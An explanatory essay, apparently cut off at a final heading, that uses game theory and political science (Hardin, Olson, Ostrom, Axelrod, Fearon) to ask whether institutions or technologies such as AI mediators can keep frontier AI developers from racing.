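# Whether better institutions can solve coordination failures in AI development

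## Coordination failures, institutions and the competition to build advanced AI

A coordination failure occurs when parties each act sensibly on their own but end up with an outcome they all like less than another they could have reached together. Overfishing and arms races are familiar examples. In the development of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), the suspected failure is that companies and governments may each have reason to build faster than they would if they could decide together. One proposed remedy is an institution, meaning a lasting set of rules, such as a fishing quota, that changes what parties know, expect or gain. An institution in this sense may or may not have an organisation to run it.

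### Two developers, each willing to wait

In June 2026 Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that the company expected to slow or pause its work if other developers at or near the frontier did so too, in a way that others could check. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told reporters in July that pacing development was "in everyone's interest" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The same week more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Fortune, 2026).

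Two developers each appear willing to wait if the other does. Whether they wait depends on what each would do if it were certain that the other had stopped. Favaro and Clark themselves acknowledge the temptation to continue, since a developer that does so while others pause could take the lead.

Suppose each developer would rather continue when it knows its rival has stopped. The two are then in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer joint restraint to joint defection. The numbers below rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with developer A's rank first in each cell.

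| Prisoner's dilemma | B waits | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A rushes | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B waits, A gets 4 by rushing and 3 by waiting. If B rushes, A gets 2 by rushing and 1 by waiting. A therefore does better by rushing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both rush and get 2, when both could have had 3 by waiting. Promising each other to wait doesn't change these payoffs. Even if A completely believes B's promise, A still gets more by rushing than by waiting.

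The prisoner's dilemma gets its name from a story Albert Tucker told to explain a game devised by Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher. Two of their colleagues had played the game a hundred times in a row in early 1950. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* covers this history. In the version in *Social Dilemmas*, a suspect who confesses while the other stays silent goes free, and the silent one gets ten years. They get three years each if both stay silent and seven each if both confess.

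Suppose instead that each developer would prefer to stop if it were certain the other had stopped, because it fears what a rushed model might do more than it wants the lead. This is a stag hunt, a game in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to cooperate, and to defect if it does not. In Jean-Jacques Rousseau's original example, two hunters can catch a deer only by working together, but either can catch a rabbit alone.

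| Stag hunt | B waits | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A rushes | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Only the 3 and the 4 have changed places. Rushing is still the best reply to rushing, but waiting is now the best reply to waiting. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, outcomes that neither side would leave on its own. The prisoner's dilemma has only one, in which both rush.

What A does in the stag hunt therefore depends on what A expects B to do. If A thinks B will wait with probability *p*, and the payoff ranks are treated as actual amounts, waiting is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) and rushing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Waiting is better when *p* is above one half, and a promise from B can be enough to raise it that far. Once A believes B, A wants to wait. B can see this and wants to wait too, so neither has a reason to break its word. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation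 makes rushing worth exactly 1 more than waiting at every value of *p*, so no amount of trust makes waiting the better choice.

Even in the stag hunt, a promise to wait works only if the other developer believes it, and there is reason to doubt it. A developer that had privately decided to rush would make the same promise as an honest one, because it would get 3 rather than 2 if its rival waited. The confidence required also depends on the payoffs. If waiting alone were a disaster, worth −5 instead of 1, A would have to be more than seven-eighths sure that B would wait before waiting made sense, although both would still like joint waiting best.

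Researchers disagree about which payoff table fits AI, and the answer can depend on how dangerous the parties think the technology is, as in a race model described in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* It is also hard to tell which game a company is in from what it does. Lotz (2026) reported at the end of November, in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, that Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next model (the first large stage of building one) until at least January because of safety and security concerns. A company may do that because it fears its own model, regardless of what it expects its rivals to do.

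### What an institution can add to a promise

The prisoner's dilemma involves both free riding and a commitment problem. Free riding means benefiting from others' restraint without showing the same restraint. For example, a company that skips its safety tests can still profit from the public trust that more careful companies have earned. A commitment problem arises when a party cannot convince others that it will keep a promise once it would gain by breaking it. If a laboratory promises to stop when its rival stops, the rival knows that stopping would give the laboratory its best chance of getting ahead.

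Self-enforcing agreements avoid both problems, because each party prefers to join and keep them even when no higher authority can compel it to. For example, drivers keep to the same side of the road even where there are no police, because a driver who switched sides would risk a crash.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, repetition can make a bargain self-enforcing even in a prisoner's dilemma, because players who meet again can reward or punish each other's earlier moves. Suppose each developer waits until the other rushes, and from then on always rushes. Breaking the deal gains a developer 1 point immediately (4 rather than 3) but loses it 1 point in every later round (2 rather than 3). The developer does at least as well by keeping the deal if all the later rounds together matter at least as much to it as the present one. This works only if the rival notices the breach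 and there are later rounds. If the lead that Favaro and Clark have in mind were big enough to decide the contest, the rival would have no chance to punish the breach.

Where an agreement will not hold by itself, there are three separate jobs an institution might do.

One way institutions can help is by showing who complies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access to verify whether it follows its own safety practices and commitments. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Such verification may be enough in a stag hunt, where evidence that the others are waiting gives each party a reason to wait.

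Detection alone does not solve a prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, both sides would still rush even if each could see exactly what the other was doing, so someone also has to make waiting the better choice. A fine of 2 points on rushing does this if every offender is caught. It cuts the payoff from rushing from 4 to 2 when the rival waits and from 2 to 0 when the rival rushes, while waiting brings 3 and 1. The fewer offenders inspectors catch, the larger the fine has to be. Because rushing starts out 1 point ahead, the fine multiplied by the chance of catching an offender must be more than 1. A fine of 2 works if inspectors catch more than half of offenders, and a fine of 10 works if they catch more than a tenth. If there is no chance of detection, no fine is large enough.

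Rewards can change companies' behavior just as fines can. Amodei (2026) claims in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that other companies become much more interested in a responsible practice once a few job candidates tell them it was why they chose Anthropic. This is a chief executive's account of his own company's influence, but the mechanism is plausible.

The parties must still settle who bears the burdens, and disagreement over this can prevent a deal that everyone wants. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* uses the standard example of two friends who would each rather go to a concert together than alone, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Neither can free ride, because a friend who breaks the arrangement also sits alone. They may still fail to meet, and if the choice recurs, each has a reason to hold out now for better terms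 later.

Limits on AI would raise the same difficulty. A freeze at today's level of capability would suit whoever is ahead, while those behind would do better under a rule that let them catch up first. Favaro and Clark write that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Each of those choices would favour some parties over others. Legislators have already made a choice of this sort. Some provisions of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to developers with annual revenue of $500 million or more. The threshold is meant to spare small companies the burden, but Lawfare notes that startups dispute whether it does.

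### Competition between companies and competition between states

Both companies and states compete to build advanced AI. Companies compete for customers, investors and staff, and governments can force them to follow rules. States compete for economic and military advantage, and there is no higher government that can force them to do the same.

In principle, companies in one country already have an enforcer, because a legislature can pass one law for all of them, so that none has to trust the others' promises. OpenAI took roughly this position in June 2026, arguing that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately determine the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In his November essay, Amodei also called for legislation on frontier AI, including limits on pace, while taking some first steps voluntarily at Anthropic.

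Some arrangements fall between a promise and a law. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal for what developers should do when one of them finds dangerous capabilities in a model, has four versions: developers pause voluntarily, they agree with each other in advance to pause, they share an auditor, or the law requires them to pause. Under the middle two, developers may break competition law by agreeing to hold back a product. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. According to the ABC News report, Altman thought OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing AI safety.

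Nobody can pass a law that binds all states. Chatham House, a London international affairs institute, finds that most international institutions lack the means to constrain the leading AI states and companies, and that the United Nations generally cannot override a sovereign government on technology. An agreement between the United States and China would have to be self-enforcing or depend on the pressure each could put on the other.

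The main reason to distinguish the levels is that they interact. A law that binds every American developer relieves each one of the fear that another American developer will overtake it, but not of the fear that a Chinese developer will. To Washington, the law may therefore look like a risky unilateral slowdown, even if it solves the problem between American companies. Axios reported this worry among American laboratories and policymakers. Amodei's September plan follows the same division. It begins with a step that one company can take by itself, then moves to coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then to an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. He expects some of these steps to be much harder than others.

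### Making a model safe, and waiting until it is

Engineers face technical questions in making a model safe, such as how to train it, test it, and tell what is happening inside it. Whether developers will wait until the model is safe is a coordination question, and it may have what the ecologist Garrett Hardin called "no technical solution".

Alignment and coordination are separate problems, and solving one doesn't solve the other. The Center on Long-Term Risk illustrates this with the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Both governments would have regarded total nuclear war as a moral catastrophe, so in a broad sense both had the right values, but they came to the brink of it because they were failing to bargain. Two AI systems that did exactly what their developers wanted could reach the brink of catastrophe in the same way. Similarly, an agreement to delay development does little good if nobody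 knows how to use the time. Amodei thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 had this problem, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had then, but he thinks this is no longer the case.

The two questions do overlap in verification, which is how parties check whether others are keeping an agreement. Building a device that detects a large training run is an engineering problem, but using it also requires non-technical decisions about who may install it in whose data centre and what happens when it finds something.

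### Three positions

One position is that only institutions can solve coordination failures, because rules, inspection, penalties and shared decisions change each party's reasons for rushing, while cleverer participants and better engineering do not. A second is that technology and more capable decision-makers can solve them, by making safety so easy that nobody gains from skipping it, by making cheating easy to see, or by finding bargains that today's negotiators miss. A third is that states competing for power will refuse binding limits on AI, however well designed. The Council on Foreign Relations describes Anthropic's conditional pause as "an extremely complex process of AI arms control", and people who hold this third position expect it to fail, like most attempts to limit a weapon that both sides want. The first and third positions are compatible, since institutions could be the only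 solution and states could still refuse to build them.

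## The argument that institutions, not intelligence, solve coordination problems

The phrase "no technical solution" comes from the weapons scientists Jerome Wiesner, a former science adviser to President Kennedy, and Herbert York, a former director of research and engineering at the Pentagon. In *National Security and the Nuclear Test Ban*, Wiesner and York (1964) described a nuclear arms race in which each side grew stronger but less safe. They estimated that a Soviet attack could have caused millions of American casualties in the early 1950s, tens of millions by the late 1950s, and about 100 million by 1964, although American weapons had improved throughout.

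Wiesner and York saw no way for engineers to reverse this. In the Battle of Britain, the defenders won by shooting down about a tenth of the attacking aircraft on each raid, because the average bomber then delivered only about ten loads. An attacker with thermonuclear missiles could fire ten at every important target and needed only one to arrive, so a defence that stopped 90 percent would still fail. Work on defence also spurred work on offence. After American engineers began work on Nike-Zeus, a system for shooting down incoming warheads, missile designers developed decoys and rockets that released several warheads, and the government abandoned Nike-Zeus before it entered service. They concluded that governments that looked only to science and technology for solutions would make the situation worse.

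Four years later, Garrett Hardin quoted their judgement in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968). He left aside whether it was right about nuclear weapons and asked what other problems had no technical solution. He defined a technical solution as one that requires "a change only in the techniques of the natural sciences", with little or no change in human values or ideas of morality. His first example was winning at noughts and crosses against an opponent who fully understands the game. A player can do so only by abandoning the game, for example by hitting the opponent over the head or falsifying the records.

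Hardin's main example was a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps everything it earns, while all the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing. Suppose an extra animal earns its owner 1 but causes 2 in damage, split evenly among ten herdsmen. The owner gains 1 and loses 0.2, so he adds the animal. If all ten do the same, each gains 1 and loses 2, which makes this a ten-player prisoner's dilemma.

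His remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" by a majority of the people affected. He used "coercion" to mean anything from the law against bank robbery to taxes and parking meters. He had no faith in appeals to conscience, because people who respond to them lose ground to people who don't. He thought such appeals also carry the unintended message that anyone who complies is a simpleton who has let others take advantage.

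Hardin wrote this to argue that people must give up the freedom to have as many children as they like. He was too confident about that. The average number of births per woman worldwide has since fallen by about half, and most of the countries where it fell never forced anyone to have fewer children. His logic can be sound for a pasture and still mislead someone who applies it to every problem. His definition of a problem with no technical solution should also change slightly, because Wiesner and York wanted a treaty, which can work without changing anybody's morals. It makes more sense to say that a problem has no technical solution when solving it takes a change in values or in rules.

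### The argument in four premises

Applied to AI, the argument runs like this:

1. The parties already know of an outcome that all of them would prefer.
2. Making each of them better at pursuing its own interest leaves the payoffs as they were, so they still miss that outcome.
3. Institutions can change the payoffs, or what the parties know and expect of one another.
4. AI development has this structure.

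If all four are true, developers who want to escape a race need institutions, and greater intelligence will not get them out by itself.

The first premise is easier to accept for traffic or overfishing than for AI. A developer that thinks advanced models are fairly safe may prefer a fast race to a slow one, even if it could set the pace for everyone. In that case the developers disagree about risk, and better evidence might do more to settle the disagreement than a treaty would.

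The classic source for the second premise is the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which argues that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not act for their common interest unless someone coerces them or offers each of them a separate reward for contributing. Olson thought this was true even when everyone agreed on the goal and how to reach it. His dictionary entry *collective action* (2008) gives the example of farmers who would all profit from a tariff on imports. A farmer who pays dues to the organisation lobbying for the tariff bears that cost alone, but he gets the tariff whether or not he pays, and his dues are most unlikely to affect the outcome. A more intelligent farmer would have the same incentive not to pay and would only recognise it sooner.

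The writer Dror Poleg makes the same point with self-driving cars. If every car were superintelligent but looked for the fastest route for its own passenger, there would still be traffic jams. A car that cut through a side street might save its passenger three minutes and slow a whole neighbourhood. Traffic would flow if the cars followed a system that made some of them wait, but Poleg doubts that people would accept one. Experimenters have also tested the premise directly by comparing the effects of more capable players with those of better rules.

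I would be a mistake to push the second premise too far, though, because Olson himself made an exception for small groups.

 

Olson explains that in a group of two firms, each gets half the benefit of whatever it does for both, and each can see how the other's choices affect its profits, so they have good reason to bargain. Each member's share of the benefit falls to a tenth in a group of ten and a millionth in a group of a million. Only a handful of companies work at the frontier of AI, so by this reasoning they have a better chance of cooperating than a large group would. Olson still expected most small groups to fall short of the best outcome, with the largest members bearing more than their share of the cost. He also said that small groups succeed when they have time to bargain, and companies in a race may not have that time.

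Another gap is that the premise covers skill in pursuing one's interests but leaves out inventions that change those interests, such as a way to make AI safe with almost no extra money or time. The four premises therefore show that intelligence is not enough to solve coordination problems, but they don't show that only an institution could.

The third premise is familiar from domestic law. One person's pollution makes too little difference to notice, so people have little reason to cut it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* cites this as a reason we pass laws that force them to. The premise is harder to defend for states, because they have no legislature above them. The political scientist Robert Keohane tried to defend it in *After Hegemony* (1984) while accepting the pessimists' assumption that states are rational and self-interested.

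Keohane built on the economist Ronald Coase, who had argued that parties can bargain their way to an efficient result if bargaining costs nothing, everyone has full information and it is clear who is liable for what. Governments usually meet none of these conditions when they deal with each other. International institutions can partly make up for this, without punishing anybody, by giving governments a regular place to negotiate, a shared standard for what counts as a breach, and better information about what the others are doing. Because the same governments meet over many issues, a reputation for breaking agreements can also hurt a government in other negotiations.

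One of Keohane's cases was the oil market. When the Iranian revolution disrupted supplies in 1979, importing countries and companies rushed to stock up because they feared that others would, which drove up the price for everyone. The International Energy Agency, which importing countries had founded five years earlier, did little to stop them. When war between Iraq and Iran cut supplies in 1980, the agency urged its members to draw on their stocks and stay out of the market for immediate delivery, and the panic was much smaller. Keohane gave the agency some of the credit, although stocks were also fuller by then. The example fits a stag hunt best. Importers had little wish to hoard oil if others did not, so reassurance could do much to prevent a panic, which it could not do in a prisoner's dilemma.

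The remaining premise, the fourth, depends on which game AI developers are playing, so someone can accept everything Olson and Keohane wrote and still reject this premise.

### A pasture that its users governed

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom raised the best-known objection to Hardin. Her *Governing the Commons* (1990) collected cases in which people who shared a resource had made and enforced their own rules, some for centuries, without an outside ruler. Ostrom also called Olson's claim "provocative" and noted that it became known as the "zero contribution thesis".

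One of these commons, in the Swiss Alpine village of Törbel, was almost exactly the pasture Hardin described. The villagers own their fields privately but share the high meadows where their cattle graze in summer. In 1483 they signed articles that set up an association to regulate the shared land. Buying land in the village did not give an outsider the right to use the meadows, and the existing members decided whom to admit. A 1517 rule barred any citizen from sending more cows up the mountain than he could feed through the winter. Winter fodder came from a family's own land, so the limit on each herd depended on land the neighbours could see.

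A local official fined anyone who sent too many cows to pasture and kept half of the fine, which gave him a reason to look for violations. The villagers also counted the cows as they went up, because each family's share of the summer's cheese depended on the number it had sent. Citizens voted on the statutes, and the cattle owners met every year to discuss the rules and elect the people who ran the association.

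Ostrom compared cases like this one with others that had failed, and identified eight design principles. Lasting arrangements tend to have clear limits on who may use the resource, and rules that suit local conditions. The users help to change those rules, and whoever monitors compliance answers to the users. Penalties start small and grow with repeated or serious offences, and there are cheap ways to settle disputes. Higher authorities respect the users' right to organise. In large systems, small organisations sit inside bigger ones. Törbel illustrates several of these principles, most clearly in its limits on membership, its winter rule and its use of an official with a stake in catching offenders.

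None of this hurts the third premise, because Törbel had a strict institution. Ostrom refuted the idea that institutions have to be imposed from above, and Hardin later conceded that he should have written about an *unmanaged* commons. Her result is encouraging for states, which have no authority above them, but the conditions in Törbel were favorable. Cows are easy to count, unlike secret training runs. The families expected to live beside each other for generations, and nobody could gain permanent control of the meadow by grazing it hard for one summer. The resources she studied each lay within one country and had between about 50 and 15,000 users.

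### Cooperation without an organisation

Another objection is that the parties may not need an organisation, because they will meet again. The idea is old. Taylor's *Introduction to The Possibility of Cooperation* contrasts Thomas Hobbes, who in effect treated the prisoner's dilemma as a game played once, with David Hume, who gave future benefits an important place in his account.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran computer tournaments, described in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), in which programs submitted by experts played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other. The simplest entry, Anatol Rapoport's "tit for tat", won the first tournament. It cooperated on the first move and then copied the other player's previous move. Axelrod published the results and invited new entries. He received 62, many from people trying to improve on tit for tat, but tit for tat won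 again.

Axelrod also worked out when tit for tat is stable, meaning that no other strategy does better against it. In his tournaments, a player got 5 points for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for joint cooperation, 1 for joint defection and 0 for cooperating against a defector. Let *w* be the weight a player gives to the next round compared with the present one. Against tit for tat, always cooperating is worth 3/(1 − *w*). Alternating between defection and cooperation brings 5, then 0, then 5 again, which is worth 5/(1 − *w*²). Cooperation is at least as good when 3(1 + *w*) is at least 5, so *w* must be at least two-thirds. Deterring permanent defection only requires a *w* of at least one-half.

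This is an exception to the claim that cooperation needs an organisation. With AI, the prospect of a decisive lead could make *w* too small to sustain cooperation. Mistakes can also disrupt it. Suppose two developers both play tit for tat with the payoffs in the earlier prisoner's dilemma table, and one wrongly believes that the other has rushed. It rushes in reply, the other retaliates in the next round, and from then on they take turns rushing. Each alternates between payoffs of 4 and 1, averaging 2.5 instead of the 3 that continued waiting would have brought.

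Axelrod advised promoting cooperation by making the future matter more, for example by splitting one large exchange into many small ones. A treaty that reduces weapons in stages does this, and regular inspections make mistakes less likely. Institutions and repetition therefore often work together, and an institution may be most useful where repetition alone is too weak to sustain cooperation.

### Who builds the institution?

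The third objection, which is harder to answer, is that if an institution benefits everybody, each party would like the others to go to the trouble of creating it. Olson wrote that large groups will not even form organisations to pursue their common goals without coercion or separate rewards. When Hardin used the phrase "mutually agreed upon", he assumed a kind of agreement that his herdsmen were unable to reach.

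Part of the reply is that founding an institution can be a different game from the one it is meant to fix. Suppose two developers in a prisoner's dilemma can each sign a court-enforced contract to wait that takes effect only if both sign. A developer that signs while its rival refuses can still rush, and gets the same payoff of 2 it would have got without the contract. If both sign, both get 3, so signing never leaves either developer worse off. But someone has to supply the court, and the problem gets harder with more parties, since a contract that needs every signature gives each party a veto, and one that needs fewer lets some stay out and benefit.

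Within a country, someone has already built the institutions needed for coordination. Olson argued that governments exist because conquerors set up law and order to have more to tax. One strong party can therefore find it worthwhile to build an institution that others also use. Keohane thought the United States had done much of this after 1945, and that such arrangements can outlast the dominance that produced them because they are easier to keep than to create. This is more reassuring for trade than for AI, which has fewer existing institutions to keep.

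Institutions can also fail after they are established. The political scientist Beryl Crowe (1969), in *The Tragedy of the Commons Revisited*, described a typical life cycle for regulators. A public outcry leads to a new agency, the public relaxes, and the organised interests that the agency is supposed to control press it to serve them instead. Eventually the agency recruits its administrators from the industry it regulates. Olson's logic also applies here, since a small industry has much more reason to keep lobbying than a large public has to keep watching. Anyone proposing an agency for AI has to deal with this problem. Hardin knew the danger and said the great challenge was to invent ways to keep custodians honest, but he didn't say how to do it.

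Institutions are possible, since plenty exist, but the objection shows that "build an institution" is an incomplete answer until someone explains why the parties would build it and what would stop it from decaying.

### What would remain if the engineering succeeded

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, applied this argument to AI in a March 2025 essay that describes safety as a never-ending struggle over institutions. He compares AI to nuclear technology. Engineers have largely solved what he calls the "nuclear alignment" problem, in that reactors reliably produce energy and bombs reliably destroy cities when their users want them to, but people are still in danger from nuclear war. He argues that, similarly, making AI systems do what their operators intend is enough for safety only if those operators are reliably responsible and no disaster arises from interactions among many systems.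 He would put more effort into government capacity, transparency and preparation for disasters.

In their 2026 Noema essay *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, Weyl, Evans and White use the term "reverse alignment" for the neglected work of redesigning institutions, norms and skills so that societies can use AI safely and share its benefits widely. Weyl and White work at Microsoft, so some people inside the industry hold this view too. However, the essay is mostly about how society absorbs AI, and a country could do that well and still be in a race to develop it. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) apply similar thinking to AI agents. They say an agent's alignment depends on the environment it acts in as well as on the individual model.

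Even if engineers could measure exactly a model's chance of causing a catastrophe, they could not settle whether that risk is acceptable. If the chance were one in a thousand, somebody with a disease that the model might help to cure could accept it, and somebody who expected only to lose a job could refuse it. Neither would be wrong about the measurement. Hardin thought that societies can weigh such different goods against each other, and already do so without admitting it, but that the arguments begin once they do it openly. Crowe doubted that people who no longer shared values could agree on the weights at all.

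People also have to choose how to divide the gains. Hardin listed ways to ration entry to a crowded national park, including an auction, a test of merit, a lottery and a queue. He found all of them objectionable but said that people must choose one anyway. An agreement to limit AI would similarly have to say who may train the largest models and what everyone else gets in return, and technical facts don't determine either answer.

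Another problem is who has the right to decide. Hardin wanted the consent of a majority of those affected. AI could affect nearly everyone alive, but only a few companies and governments are able to strike a deal, and that deal could solve their coordination problem and still be bad for everyone else. Olson points out that small groups of firms are good at colluding to raise prices, and quotes Adam Smith's suspicion that when people in the same trade meet, the conversation ends in a conspiracy against the public. An agreement between leading AI companies to hold back products would look much the same to outsiders, whatever the companies' motives. Legitimacy is partly a practical matter, because people who think a rule was imposed on them for someone else's benefit have less reason to obey it.

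Weyl and colleagues cite India's Aadhaar scheme as a system that worked technically but failed some of the people it was meant to serve. It gave more than 1.3 billion people a biometric identity and helped bring hundreds of millions into the banking system, but when authentication failed, some of the poorest lost access to food rations and pensions. Better scanners would reduce the number of failures, but people would still have to make rules about whether someone whose scan fails can receive food.

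All this supports the claim that the question is not *purely* technical, but it is still partly technical. Wiesner and York objected to looking for solutions in science and technology *only*. Hardin's quotation stopped just before they said that they were optimistic. They hoped that the partial test ban would lead to a comprehensive one, and they valued the policing and inspection procedures that negotiators had nearly agreed on in Geneva. Such procedures need instruments. A ban on underground tests, for example, is much easier to police if seismologists can tell an explosion from an earthquake. Better detectors could therefore help to end the arms race, even though better missile defences had fed it.

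Steven Byrnes, who works on technical alignment, made a similar point in reply to Casper. He thinks that safety requires both technical and institutional progress, and that Casper wrote as if people had to choose. Casper answered that alignment methods are more likely than not already good enough, which Byrnes strongly disputes. Casper needs that claim to argue for moving effort away from engineering, but not to argue for institutions. Byrnes drew a comparison with laboratories that study dangerous viruses, complaining that one in Wuhan was doing so under inadequate precautions although much stricter containment existed. He thought inventing the stricter containment was still worthwhile, and that some people should make it cheaper and easier to use while others worked on getting laboratories to use it.

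## The argument that technology and greater intelligence can solve them

People who expect technology to solve coordination failures agree that rivals often miss a deal they would all prefer. They want to identify the obstacles because engineers might be able to remove them. The best-known list comes from the political scientist James Fearon, who asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why states fight when fighting harms both sides.

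Suppose two states dispute land worth 100. State A has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and fighting would do damage worth 10 to each side. War is then worth 50 to A (60 minus 10) and 30 to B (40 minus 10), so both would do better with any peaceful split that gives A between 50 and 70. Fearon showed that such a range exists under very broad conditions. Explaining a war therefore requires showing what kept the two sides from agreeing on a split, not just that a state expected to gain from fighting.

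One such obstacle is private information. B may know that its army is stronger than A thinks, but B can't convince A by saying so, because a weak B would say the same thing to get a better split. On 21 July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures by Austria-Hungary against Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect in Berlin. Sometimes telling the truth would also destroy the advantage. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could win a war, while Japan's chief of staff thought his own side had an even chance. Japan couldn't correct the Russians by explaining how it planned to fight, because they would then have prepared for the attack.

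Another obstacle is the commitment problem. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise not to shoot. Repeated interaction sustained cooperation in Axelrod's tournaments, but it doesn't help here because a gunslinger who is killed after trusting the other can't retaliate later.

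The land example can also show this. Suppose A's chance of winning is 75 percent if it strikes first and 45 percent if B does. A can expect 65 from attacking first, so it won't settle for less. B can expect 45 from attacking first, so it won't let A have more than 55. Both would still prefer a 60–40 split to a war they started at the same time, but neither would keep to it. Fearon doubted that the advantage of striking first has often been this large, even in 1914. He thought a different commitment problem was more common, in which a rising state can't promise not to exploit its strength later, so a rival attacks while it still can. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that commitment problems like these create a significant risk of pre-emptive war over advanced AI.

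Stakes such as a throne can also be hard to divide. Fearon found this explanation less convincing, because rivals can compensate the loser, take turns or draw lots. Another political scientist, Powell (2006), argued that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem, because two princes could toss a coin for the throne if each trusted the other to accept the result.

Greater intelligence would help with some failures that are not on this list. Leaders can misjudge a war because it is too complicated for them, and more capable advisers would make fewer such mistakes. But perfectly rational leaders could still fail to agree because they hide information or cannot make promises that others will believe. To solve this problem, a technology has to change what the parties can safely reveal and credibly commit to.

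### Delegates that search for deals

The most modest proposal is to use AI to lower the cost of bargaining. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) starts from Ronald Coase's work on the costs of using a market, such as learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and monitoring compliance. AI agents may be able to do these tasks at almost no cost. If so, deals that were never worth anyone's time would become worthwhile, and economists could try market designs that had been too laborious to use.

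Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, extends the idea from shopping to politics in *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* (2026). In its sketch, an AI delegate questions the person or organisation it represents, negotiates with other delegates through a neutral system, and returns with a proposal and an explanation of the trade-offs.

AI delegates could be especially useful when the main prize is hard to divide, because they can search many other issues for ways to compensate the loser. A laboratory that agreed not to be first might get early access to its rival's model or a share of the revenue. With a dozen parties, there would be too many such packages for any human team to work through.

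But a delegate has to know what its principal wants, which is harder in some negotiations than in others. Shahidi and colleagues point out that someone selling a house mostly cares about the price and speed of the sale, while a buyer may care about dozens of things, from the commute to the schools. A government deciding what limits on AI it could accept is more like the buyer. They also warn that using an agent can be sensible for each person but still lead to a poor overall result, for example because agents flood a market with enquiries.

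Fear of what a rival would learn during negotiations is probably a bigger obstacle to agreement among the leading AI companies than the time and effort of bargaining. There are only a few of these companies, and their executives can phone each other.

### A pause that neither laboratory dares to propose

Suppose two laboratories would each accept a six-month pause if the other paused too. Laboratory A thinks there is an even chance that B is willing. A would gain 4 from an accepted proposal and lose 6 from a refused one, because B would learn that A was worried or falling behind, and investors might hear of it too. The expected value of proposing is half of 4 minus half of 6, or −1, so A keeps quiet. B makes the same calculation, so neither pauses, although both would have accepted a proposal.

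Now suppose each laboratory sends a secret yes or no to a mediator, which announces a deal only if both answers are yes. If B answers no, it hears "no deal" whatever A answered, so it can't tell whether A was willing. A therefore risks nothing by answering yes, and a yes is worth half of 4, or 2. Both laboratories answer yes and get a deal.

*Using AI and cryptography to make cooperation rational* proposes using a language model to find compromises between rivals' confidential offers. Its author presents the idea as an untested sketch, and Anthropic's model Claude drafted the text. Cryptographers can already compute an agreed formula from several people's secret numbers without revealing the numbers. That would be enough for a plain yes or no, but real offers come with conditions. A laboratory might accept a pause on training above a certain size, provided safety research is exempt, while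 its rival defines safety research differently. A language model could compare the two positions and suggest a compromise that neither side had thought of.

With two laboratories, one that is willing to stop and hears "no deal" knows the other refused, so the sketch's claim that no party learns why a deal failed is only half true. With three or more, a willing laboratory can't tell which of the others refused. The protection that matters most in the example still holds, because a laboratory that refuses never finds out whether its rival was willing to stop.

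Some theory supports the hope that a mediator with no power to enforce a settlement can help. In *Mediation and Peace*, Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) compared an arbitrator who can enforce a settlement with a mediator who can only recommend one. In their model, the mediator prevents conflict just as well. The mediator hears each side in confidence and words the recommendations so that a strong side never learns that its opponent is weak, which direct talks can't do.

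The best scheme in the model still lets some disputes end in war. If two sides that both claimed to be strong always got a peaceful settlement, weak sides would claim to be strong too. When experimenters tried mediation with human players, it made the players more honest but did not make peace more frequent.

Laboratories again have a reason to misreport when they settle the terms. Suppose laboratory A, which is ahead, could accept a pause of at most eight months, and laboratory B thinks anything under four isn't worthwhile. A mediator that splits the difference proposes six. If A pretends that its limit is five, the proposal falls to four and a half. If B pretends that it needs seven, the proposal rises to seven and a half. If both pretend, the mediator reports that no deal exists. Forethought accepts that known impossibility theorems mean lying to the mediator will sometimes benefit a party.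 It hopes for designs in which lying rarely helps, or in which a party can't easily tell when it would.

### Trusting the machine and its maker

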